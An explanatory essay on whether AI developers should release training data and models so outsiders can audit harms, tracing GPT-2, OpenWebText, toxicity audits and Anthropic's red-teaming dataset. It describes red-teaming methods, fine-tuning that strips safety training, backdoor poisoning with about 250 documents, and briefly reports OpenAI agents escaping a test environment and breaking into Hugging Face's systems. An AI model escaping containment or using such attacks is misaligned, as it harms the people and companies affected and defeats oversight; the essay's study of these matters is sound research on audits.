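# Releasing datasets and models so that outsiders can find harms before misuse does

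## Why outsiders would need a model's training data to find its harms

A modern AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. A developer gathers a large body of text, images or other material, called the training data, and runs a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program can continue or imitate material like it well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Most users see neither the data nor the weights. They send the model an input, such as a question, and get an output back.

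Harm can come from any of these parts. A chatbot may insult its users, recite a stranger's phone number or explain how to commit a crime. A dataset, a fixed collection of training data, may contain illegal pictures even if no model ever reproduces them. Developers look for such faults before they release a model, often by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully. Developers also decide how much outsiders may examine, and researchers have argued since about 2019 over how much that should be.

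### What a developer can release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts of an AI system into three overlapping groups. The first is the model itself, which outsiders may be able to query or download. The second helps people analyse risk and includes the training data, records of how the developer chose it, and the results of the developer's own tests. The third helps people rebuild the model and includes the training code, its settings and a technical paper. The groups overlap because rebuilding a model exactly also requires its original training data. Solaiman wrote that developers may withhold the risk-analysis parts because of intellectual property, consent or privacy.

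Solaiman then arranged releases along a gradient from fully closed to fully open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first, the rest later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted access | A website or app that passes inputs to the model | Midjourney |
| Access through a programming interface (API) | Queries from the outsider's own software, sometimes further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
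| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

More open releases are easier to audit, but their misuse is harder to control. A model also may not stay at the level of access its developer chose. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

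The difference between the last two rows matters most to anyone who wants to inspect training data. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, whether or not its training data is available. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and intermediate versions. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 yes-or-no questions about how the developer first trained the model. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points, and the 14 releases with substantial access to data and code averaged 16.07. Part of that difference comes from the method, because the availability of data and code helped decide both the grouping and the score. However, none of the 27 open-weight releases described its data well enough for an outsider to reproduce it. Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve with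 time. Meta's report on its first Llama model named the data sources and their proportions, but its later reports had no equivalent breakdown.

Users have also moved away from models with disclosed and available training data, which fell from 79.3% of model downloads in 2022 to 39.8% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Partial documentation does not make up for the missing data, and in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, only 7 of 39 models came with a full account of how the developer had selected and cleaned the data.

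### Two norms that a developer can follow separately

Two proposed norms would change what developers publish. Under the first, developers would release training data so that outside experts could look for harms nobody told them to look for. This is called a free-form audit, because the auditor rather than the developer chooses the questions and methods. Under the second, developers would routinely publish findings of harm without treating each one as a reason to withhold the model.

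The second norm addresses a problem of incentives. If every published fault puts a release at risk, a developer does best by not looking for faults or by keeping quiet about those it finds. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) noted in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and they expected AI developers to face similar temptations. Under the norm, a developer can still withhold a model because of what tests find, but admitting a fault does not automatically mean losing the product.

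*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The companies tended to disclose that they had tested their models for risks, though often in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two scores are only loosely comparable because the indicators and the set of companies had both changed. A developer can even publish the attacks that broke its own model, as Anthropic did in 2022, while withholding the weights and training data.

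A developer can also release data and leave it to others to find out what is in it. All 14 of the more open releases that Islam and Zaman examined gave outsiders enough to reproduce the data, yet only three adequately reported which subjects the data covered and none reported which languages. Releasing data also carries different risks from publishing findings, because released data can expose the people who appear in it, while a published finding can teach someone an attack. Evidence that one practice is safe is therefore weak evidence about the other.

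Some scholars want public disclosure of audit results to be required by law, not just expected as a norm. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a 2022 recommendation to this effect by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, who argued that harms to marginalised groups are otherwise less likely to surface.

### The argument for releasing data

The case for the first norm rests on four premises.

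1. Developers cannot list in advance every harm that a model or its training data may cause.
2. People outside the company know of harms that the developer does not.
3. An auditor who reads the training data can find contents, and causes of bad behaviour, that the model's outputs may hide.
4. If someone finds a harm early, someone can fix it before anyone exploits it.

If all four hold, then a developer who releases training data makes it more likely that repair comes before misuse.

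In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues started from Tay and tried to reduce such oversights through automation. Working at DeepMind, they had one language model write half a million questions for a chatbot, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. Of the 100 phrases most likely to mark a reply as offensive, 37 did not appear in an earlier collection of conversations that paid human attackers had produced.

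That is good evidence that people writing tests by hand miss a lot. It is weaker evidence that automated tests catch what people miss, because the classifier detects only the category of harm its makers had in mind. Perez and colleagues pointed out that a hate speech detector will not flag misinformation. Automation can search more widely within a category of harm, but people still have to identify the category.

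The second premise is that outsiders might find harms that a developer's own team would miss. Anderljung and colleagues argued that no single team could have all the expertise needed to evaluate a general-purpose model. Judging whether a model helps with biological weapons, for instance, may take knowledge that only a few government bodies have. They also asked for a "searching attitude" in place of fixed tests, which a company can learn to pass, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were measuring. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests never produce.

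Meta's language model Galactica, released in 2022 with a public demonstration, illustrates the premise. Solaiman recounts that Meta withdrew the demonstration within three days because members of the public had pointed out risks such as the generation of disinformation. These critics could find the risks without seeing the training data. The first two premises support letting many people try a model, but the case for releasing its training data depends on the third.

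### What each kind of access lets an auditor find

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared what auditors can do with different kinds of access.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. That is enough to run standard tests and handwritten or automated attacks, and it reveals faults that company documentation would not. For example, asking the DeepMind chatbot for its phone number revealed that it sometimes gave the real number of a hospital.

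White-box access means access to the weights. It lets an auditor follow the model's internal calculations, compute which small change to an input would push the output furthest in a bad direction, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a black-box tester may see only refusals even if the model is able to comply. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of that safety training. An auditor with the weights can do the same to test for hidden abilities. Better black-box access narrows the difference somewhat. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that evaluators who can also read a model's written reasoning can better tell a refusal from an inability.

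The third kind, which Casper and colleagues named outside-the-box access, covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Their main example of what it can reveal is hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that auditors found in widely used training datasets after others had overlooked it. Having such images in a dataset harms the people pictured even if a model trained on it never outputs one, and the model's weights contain no list of the files used to train it.

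These kinds of access can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. An auditor with the weights can do everything a black-box auditor can, but an auditor with only the data cannot query the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same distinction, and describes outsiders' access to the training data and internal test results of the most advanced systems as "currently highly limited".

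Outsiders need the training data to trace a harm to its cause, as well as to check what the data contains. The DeepMind chatbot kept telling an offensive joke about dyslexic people, and Perez and colleagues found the joke 546 times in the training data. A developer who knows that can delete the copies before training the next version. The same study shows that an auditor may need the data even to recognise a fault. In 1,709 replies the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data, and 821 of those replies repeated a passage that appeared in the data exactly once. A reader without the data would take many such replies for ordinary prose.

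Deliberate sabotage is a harder case. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model malfunction, in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. A tester who can only query the model and does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it. If the data were released, a reader could in principle find the planted documents, but the search would not be easy because they make up so little of the text. Solaiman observed in 2023 that few tools existed for analysing datasets that large.

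Some audits don't need deep access to the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small auditing programs, varying how far into the model each program could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. In one task, the program estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the program was reasonably large, while a view of the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the unfairness being measured is a property of the model's outputs.

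In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different question. Auditors did no better than chance when they saw only the final answers, however many queries they made, but improved with more access to the model's internals. In lie detection, 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts without it. But detectors that were nearly perfect on the kind of lie they were trained on did much worse on new kinds, and for some of these, deeper access to the internals made the results even worse.

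Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, so their results bear on the third premise only by analogy. They mention an earlier exercise in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the exercise does not show how much the data contributed. The premise seems to hold for some harms (illegal or private contents, memorised text, the origin of an unwanted behaviour) but not for harms that anyone can measure from outputs alone.

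Even if auditors need the data, it doesn't follow that developers should publish it. Casper and colleagues proposed giving auditors access without publication, through research interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality contracts like those of financial auditors. Audits of unpublished data are possible, and they would satisfy the first three premises as long as the right people had access.

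Publication also makes outside audits more independent of the developer. Anderljung and colleagues list four decisions that a developer can use to steer an audit: who conducts it and what they are paid, which questions and methods it covers, what access the auditors get, and what happens to the results. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI kept control of most of these decisions. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. When a developer publishes a dataset, it gives up all four decisions for audits of that data, but it also gives up control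 over who else reads it.

### What release gives to auditors and to attackers

The fourth premise concerns timing. A developer can repair a model by deleting the offending text and retraining, blocking particular phrases, or training the model away from a bad answer. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that safety problems may cost less to fix when found early, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements. The premise also assumes that whoever finds the harm first wants it fixed.

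In 2022, Perez and colleagues compared the advantages of attackers and a company's internal red team. Attackers need only one success, while defenders have to stop every attack. Attackers may also find a class of harm that the company did not expect, and they can often reuse attacks that worked on other models. The red team can run as many tests as its computers allow, whereas outside users face limits on their queries. It can read the weights and training data, and it knows things about the model that attackers have to guess. Most importantly, it can act first and fix the model before the public uses it.

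Releasing the data changes who has these advantages. When a chatbot produces what looks like a private phone number, an insider can search the training data to learn whether the number is real or invented, but an outside attacker cannot. Once the data is public, an independent auditor can run the same search, but so can the attacker, who no longer has to extract the number from the model. Both also learn which biases and contact details the data contains, so obscurity no longer protects against misuse. Perez and colleagues thought obscurity offered limited protection anyway, because attackers can practise on similar models. The loss of that protection may therefore be small for attacks on a model's behaviour, but it could be large for personal details that were hard to find before.

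A free-form audit reduces the advantage attackers get from unexpected harms, because it brings in more people who might think of those harms. Attackers keep their other two advantages, since they still need only one success and their attacks still carry over from model to model.

The argument for releasing data depends on auditors acting before attackers, which release alone does not guarantee. If the developer publishes the data well before the model, auditors have time to read it and the developer has time to retrain. If both come out on the same day, auditors and attackers start together, but attackers have a slight advantage because they can use a fault as soon as they find it, while auditors have to persuade someone else to repair it.

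Critics of releasing datasets and models have three main objections. Attackers can read the same files as auditors. A developer can withdraw a dataset or model but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. And some training data is unlawful to share, such as images of child sexual abuse, or wrong to share, such as personal records whose subjects never agreed to publication.

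## GPT-2, 2019: a model released in stages and a dataset never released

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version of it. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in WebText, a dataset of 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion weights. Given a short opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the larger versions, the training code and WebText. Nine months later it had released every version of the model, but it never released WebText. The case helps to show what the data adds, because outsiders had all of the weights but very little of the data.

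### Four releases in nine months

In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI gave one reason for withholding the weights, code and data. It was concerned that people would use large language models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. All of these harms come from running a model. WebText could contribute to them only if someone used it to train a model, and OpenAI gave no separate reason for keeping the dataset private.

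OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It expected the delay to limit how many groups did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong one. In May it chose a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and checking for misuse in between. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, gives the dates and sizes.

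| Date | Weights in the new version | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a small part of WebText |
| August 2019 | 774 million | The first edition of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

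The last release came on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019). By then the delay protected less, because other developers had released models larger than the full GPT-2. In August, when OpenAI published the third version, it knew of no public release of a model that large. OpenAI still went through with the final stage, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

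### Misuse and bias in OpenAI's own findings

Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. This is fair evidence that amateurs had not misused the model, but weak evidence about governments and well-funded groups, which rarely plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out misuse by such groups.

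OpenAI also gave some outside researchers early access. Terrorism specialists at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. Each version produced text that used the vocabulary of its sources and mostly repeated their arguments. One output from the white supremacist version attacked Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in the collection had set out that view to rebut it.

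Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. On a scale of 10, the version with 355 million weights scored 6.07, the next larger version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. The comparison is reasonable for judging that one release, but its baseline was a model OpenAI had published three months earlier. A series of releases could each raise credibility only slightly and still produce a large increase overall.

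To test for bias, Solaiman and colleagues gave GPT-2 openings such as "God is" and sorted at least 100 continuations of each. The model tended to portray criminals as male and to associate God with Christianity. It wrote more often about sexual offences when the victim was a woman, and about shootings and beatings when the victim was a man. The two largest versions did not differ significantly, except that the full model responded somewhat better to a language in a non-Latin script. The researchers wrote that these biases "were not obvious prior to analysis", which supports the premise that developers cannot list every harm in advance.

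OpenAI then suggested possible causes, such as that Christian text might make up a larger share of the training data. It had that data, WebText, and could have counted, but it gave no count. Outsiders could not check the explanation because they had only a small sample of the documents and a list of the 1,000 most common websites, headed by Google, Archive.org and Blogspot.

### How two students rebuilt the dataset

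OpenAI had at least published an outline of how it collected WebText. It took web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes, which served as a rough sign of quality. *WebText Background*, from the documentation of the later dataset OpenWebText2, adds that OpenAI used posts up to December 2017, removed Wikipedia and duplicate pages, and cleaned the rest by rules it did not disclose.

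In 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, followed this outline. They took the links from a public archive of Reddit posts, downloaded the pages, extracted the text and dropped anything not in English. They then removed near-duplicates and very short documents. According to UCI's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), the result, OpenWebText, came to 38 gigabytes, which is close to the size of the original. But Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2* that they could not tell whether their filters matched OpenAI's, and that their attempts to reach the GPT-2 researchers failed.

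The students used OpenWebText to train a model as large as the full GPT-2, and they published it in August, before OpenAI released its own. Google supplied the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Neither student had worked on language models before, so they argued that many other people could do the same and that OpenAI's delay gave little protection.

That somewhat overstates how easy the work was, since Gokaslan and colleagues relied partly on code that others had published for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his version after talking with researchers, so persuasion can evidently slow a model's spread even when secrecy can't prevent it.

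OpenWebText mattered more than the model the students trained on it. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone. Facebook used it to help train RoBERTa, a language model that OpenAI then adapted to detect GPT-2's text. OpenAI's defence against misuse therefore relied in part on a public copy of the dataset it had withheld.

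### Toxic and unreliable text in both datasets

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared WebText with its copy, OpenWebText. They had the text of WebText but did not explain how they obtained it. Unlike OpenWebText, it came without the addresses of its source pages, which affected what they could learn from each dataset.

They measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a document as toxic if the tool gave a probability of at least 50%. To check the tool, three of them judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time. By this measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic, or roughly 340,000 documents, compared with 2.1% of the students' OpenWebText. WebText had the higher share even though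 OpenAI had blocked links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit communities.

Gehman and colleagues also searched WebText and OpenWebText for nearly identical documents to learn where WebText's text came from. They found at least 2.3 million documents, about 29% of WebText, that appeared in both. OpenWebText included the addresses of these documents, so they could look up each website in a list of reliability ratings and each link in archives of Reddit posts.

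At least 272,000 of the shared documents, about 12%, came from news sites with low or mixed reliability. At least 63,000 had appeared in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted), including at least 40,000 in The_Donald, which was quarantined, and 4,000 in WhiteRights, which was banned. The totals for all of WebText are probably higher, because Gehman and colleagues could not trace the other 71%.

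Outsiders could discover that GPT-2 could be offensive without seeing its training data. When the same team gave the model harmless openings and collected 25 continuations of each, 48% of the openings led to at least one toxic continuation. But such tests could not have revealed that OpenAI's blocklist had let so much through, or that a banned community had supplied thousands of documents. To learn this, the researchers needed the text of both datasets and the source addresses from one of them. They recommended that developers publish source addresses, dates and other collection details along with the text.

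The comparison also shows that a rebuilt dataset can suggest what kinds of harmful text to look for in the original, but is a poor guide to how much the original contains. An auditor with only OpenWebText would have estimated WebText's toxicity at half its actual level. The same auditor would have overestimated some other categories, such as threats, which Perspective API detected in 5.5% of OpenWebText but only 4.2% of WebText.

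The public dataset also helped researchers repair the model. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, and the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on the most toxic documents raised it to 77%. This is good evidence that toxic training text causes toxic output, though 23% is still a high rate for a repaired model. Blocking a list of offensive words only lowered the rate from 48% to 43%.

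All of these figures depend on Perspective API, which tends to overrate the toxicity of African American English and of text that mentions minority groups, and which misses subtler insults. Allen Institute for AI's *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the team's summary for general readers, therefore warns against taking specific results at face value. Because of the same errors, a developer who tries to reduce toxicity by deleting everything with a high score may delete a disproportionate amount of writing by Black authors.

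The audit also came too late to influence the original training of GPT-2 or GPT-3. It appeared in September 2020, ten months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, and by then OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a mixture that included an expanded version of WebText. If OpenAI had published WebText in February 2019, someone might have found the same problems before OpenAI trained GPT-3, although publication would not have guaranteed that anyone looked.

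### Auditors chosen by the developer

Before publishing the larger versions of GPT-2, OpenAI made agreements that let four outside institutions of its choosing study them: Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Stanford University's 2021 report on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) argued that closed testing cannot replace broad independent auditing. It also objected that developers who choose who gets access can favour some researchers over others.

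A developer can keep considerable control over a model it shares, as OpenAI's agreement with its partners shows. Partners could use the model only for approved purposes and had to report on their work every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, which might make a small laboratory hesitate to sign.

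OpenAI kept the group small because every additional partner made a leak or theft more likely, and each agreement took long negotiation. Solaiman and colleagues warned that private sharing should not unfairly disadvantage researchers with little computing power, and suggested vetting people once for access to several models.

Even if the partners were chosen fairly, their four projects left a gap. They dealt with disinformation, extremism, bias in outputs and the detection of machine-written text, but none examined what was in WebText. The team that examined it came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, neither of which was a partner. One case cannot prove the Stanford argument, but this one fits the claim that a developer's chosen auditors will leave important questions unasked.

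### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

OpenAI described its plan for GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Gokaslan objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, far less than OpenAI did. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted the comparison. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user automatically, but many harms from AI have no such fix.

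They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This depends partly on who would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication gives little to attackers who could have made the discovery alone or who cannot use it. It most helps those with enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to make it.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders more when an effective remedy exists and can spread quickly. In 2003, for example, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time, so publishing that flaw protected people much less than publishing a typical software flaw does.

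Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument that a publication does no harm if someone else will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, but they suggested extending their framework to accidents, such as a text generator that turns out to be racist or sexist because of its training data. WebText is an example. Learning that 4.3% of it is toxic helps an attacker little, since the pages came from the public web and GPT-2's toxic output was easy to produce without the data. It helps outside defenders a lot, because they could not have measured or traced the toxic text without the data. OpenAI could have done this itself, but its report contains no such measurements.

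Retraining a model, or training it further on cleaner text, is a partial remedy. It is easy to apply before release, when there is only one model to correct, but spreads slowly afterwards because everyone with a copy has to adopt it. On this reasoning, publication helps defenders more than attackers when the problem is toxic text or unreliable news, but not when the dataset is full of private details.

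A government with its own AI researchers could probably build a text generator usable for disinformation without help. GPT-2's weights matter more to people who can fine-tune a finished model but cannot afford to train one. Defenders gain less from publication, because large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and could have discovered the techniques themselves.

The main technical remedy is detection, and it works poorly at scale. OpenAI reported that its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and judged this too low for the detector to be used alone. Suppose, for example, that a detector misjudges 5% of human posts and 5% of machine posts, and that one post in a hundred comes from a machine. Out of 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine posts but also 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong.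 Attackers can also run their text through a public detector and post only what passes. The Grover team found that text filtered this way was harder to detect.

The other remedy is for readers to become more sceptical, but scepticism spreads slowly and may also lead people to disbelieve true reports. Publishing the weights therefore favours attackers more than publishing the data does. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

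GPT-2 seems to have done little damage, at least where OpenAI could observe it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can be used to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more, but not how much harm will follow, which depends heavily on what the model can do. The developers of some later open-weight models, including gpt-oss (2025) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026), tested them for dangerous skills before release. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a release that slightly helps attackers could still be worthwhile.

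### How far open code and data speed up copying

Another drawback of releasing training data is that it helps other groups build similar models. One researcher estimated the size of this effect from case studies of nine models like GPT-3, and gave a 90% range for each estimate. The figures are the researcher's best guesses, not measurements.

| What the developer might have published | Who would have benefited | Estimated time saved | 90% range |
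|---|---|---|---|
| Training code for GPT-3 | EleutherAI, a volunteer group building GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code for GPT-3 | Meta, building OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to process it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The estimate for data is based on little evidence. EleutherAI had to build its own dataset, the Pile, and removing duplicates from part of it took several days. The researcher guessed that the whole job took at least ten times as long. EleutherAI published the Pile and Meta reused part of it, which probably saved Meta some time as well.

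Developers were already giving away information of comparable value in their papers, which almost always listed the training settings that others would otherwise have had to find by trial and error. The researcher estimated that knowing these settings saved about 8% of the computing cost of copying GPT-3, or about $440,000, with a range from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

If these estimates are roughly right, withholding a dataset of ordinary web text delays a volunteer group by about a month and a large company by less. Auditors waited much longer for WebText, since Gehman and colleagues published their findings 19 months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The trade-off would differ for a dataset written by paid experts, because competitors could not rebuild it by downloading web pages.

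## Anthropic and Meta, 2022: publishing the harmful outputs of their own models

In August 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to make its chatbots say harmful things. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online the same month. When the chatbot made antisemitic remarks, Meta kept it online and published figures on how often users objected. OpenAI had described biases in GPT-2 three years earlier, but it had chosen which examples to show. Anthropic let outsiders read the conversations for themselves, and Meta did the same in 2023.

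### Who attacked Anthropic's models

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 people in the United States to attack the models. They recruited 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. The researchers asked participants to make the AI "behave badly" and gave a few example topics, but let them choose their own attacks. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so the collection mostly reflects the ideas of a small group.

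After each message, attackers saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic did not define "harmful" for them. It used their choices to train a second model that scores replies for harmlessness. At the end of each conversation, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and reported success about 35% of the time.

These ratings are rough. When three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, their ratings and the attacker's agreed only modestly (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.49 when the question was only whether the attack had worked. Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the success rate, because Anthropic assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had.

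The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion weights, and Anthropic tested four versions of each size. The first was a plain language model given one example conversation. The second was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The third generated 16 replies and kept the two with the best harmlessness scores. The fourth was trained to produce replies that score well, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

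Adding the 14 examples made the model no harder to attack than the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, whose earlier tests had found the examples effective. They suggested that the earlier tests had been too easy, because those tests used fixed openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues, while human attackers adapt to the replies they get. The version that filtered its own replies was the hardest to attack, though often because it dodged the question. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as their size increased.

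### Harms that did not fit the list

To find out which harms people had tried to provoke, Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers assign up to two of 20 topics to each of the same 1,000 conversations. The five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying or cheating. Attacks that asked for help with lying or cheating succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they are subtler than requests for insults.

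The label "Other" was also common. Ganguli and colleagues had based their list of labels on two published classifications of harm, companies' content moderation rules, and the 100 most harmful conversations in the dataset, but many attacks still did not fit. They concluded that a fixed set of labels is unlikely to be comprehensive. An auditor who only works through such a list would not test for those attacks and might report that the model had passed. However, reviewers may also have used "Other" for vague attacks, so its frequency does not measure how many new kinds of harm people found.

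Attackers given open instructions also missed some harms. The models had been trained partly on Python code, yet nobody in the dataset asked for a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would play an evil character on request. It produced offensive text when asked to enter "4chan mode", named after a message board known for racist posts, but the published dataset does not include this type of attack. Some attackers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Anthropic did not know whether they had the expertise to judge the answers. These gaps support the argument for letting specialists choose their own questions, because the people Anthropic hired were limited to the questions they thought of, even though they were free to ask anything.

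### Anthropic's reasons for and against release

Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against releasing the conversations. One reason for release was to strengthen a norm of sharing what red teaming finds. They also expected others to use the conversations to build filters, automate attacks and study how safety changes with a model's size. They had a precedent in Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of about 5,000 attacks on weaker chatbots, which Perez and colleagues had used as a starting point for their automated red teaming. Few groups could afford to collect such data. Anthropic had paid the attackers at least $60,000 and estimated the full cost at ten times that or more.

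Against release, they listed five risks:

- Someone could use the data to train a harmful model.
- People could pick out the nastiest replies and give Anthropic bad press.
- Readers could come across upsetting material.
- Personal information could remain in the text.
- The attacks could reveal unknown weaknesses in systems already in use.

Anthropic reduced some of these risks more than others. Because 916 attacks had tried to extract personal information, it ran an automated search for items such as addresses and social security numbers, and removed every conversation that matched. The model had made up some of the addresses, but Anthropic could not easily check whether the identity numbers were real. It also warned readers about the content and asked them not to train harmful models on it, but the request could not prevent anyone who had the file from doing so.

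Anthropic published the conversations but not the models that people had attacked. Outsiders could study successful attacks and train filters on them, but could not repeat an attack, check whether a later version resisted it, or trace a bad reply to the training data. Withholding the models also kept the least safe versions away from people who wanted to misuse them. It did less to protect other companies' chatbots, since attacks that work on one model often work on others.

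Unlike the other four risks, bad press harms the company rather than the public. Ganguli and colleagues argued that most organisations that do red teaming have strong reasons to hide the results, which contain offensive text and may embarrass them. They expected the problem to grow as more capable models produce more harmful outputs, and wanted the research community to change the incentives. Publishing despite the risk set an example, but competitors that didn't publish still avoided the embarrassment.

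They also admitted that they had decided "in a vacuum". They had consulted academics and representatives of three companies deploying language models, most of whom favoured release. They had not heard from the public or from many other disciplines. They wrote that a neutral forum for such decisions would have been better. This was a weakness in the process, because the company that stood to gain or lose from publication also judged whether the benefits to everyone else outweighed the harm.

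### BlenderBot 3: what users flagged and what they missed

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a public demonstration for adults in the United States. The chatbot had 175 billion weights and could search the internet. Within days users were sharing its worst replies. Fortune (2022) described screenshots in which it repeated a stereotype about rich Jews and gave conflicting opinions of Donald Trump. In ABC 17 News' *It didn't take long for Meta's new chatbot to say something offensive*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, advised people not to take such systems seriously because they don't understand the world they talk about.

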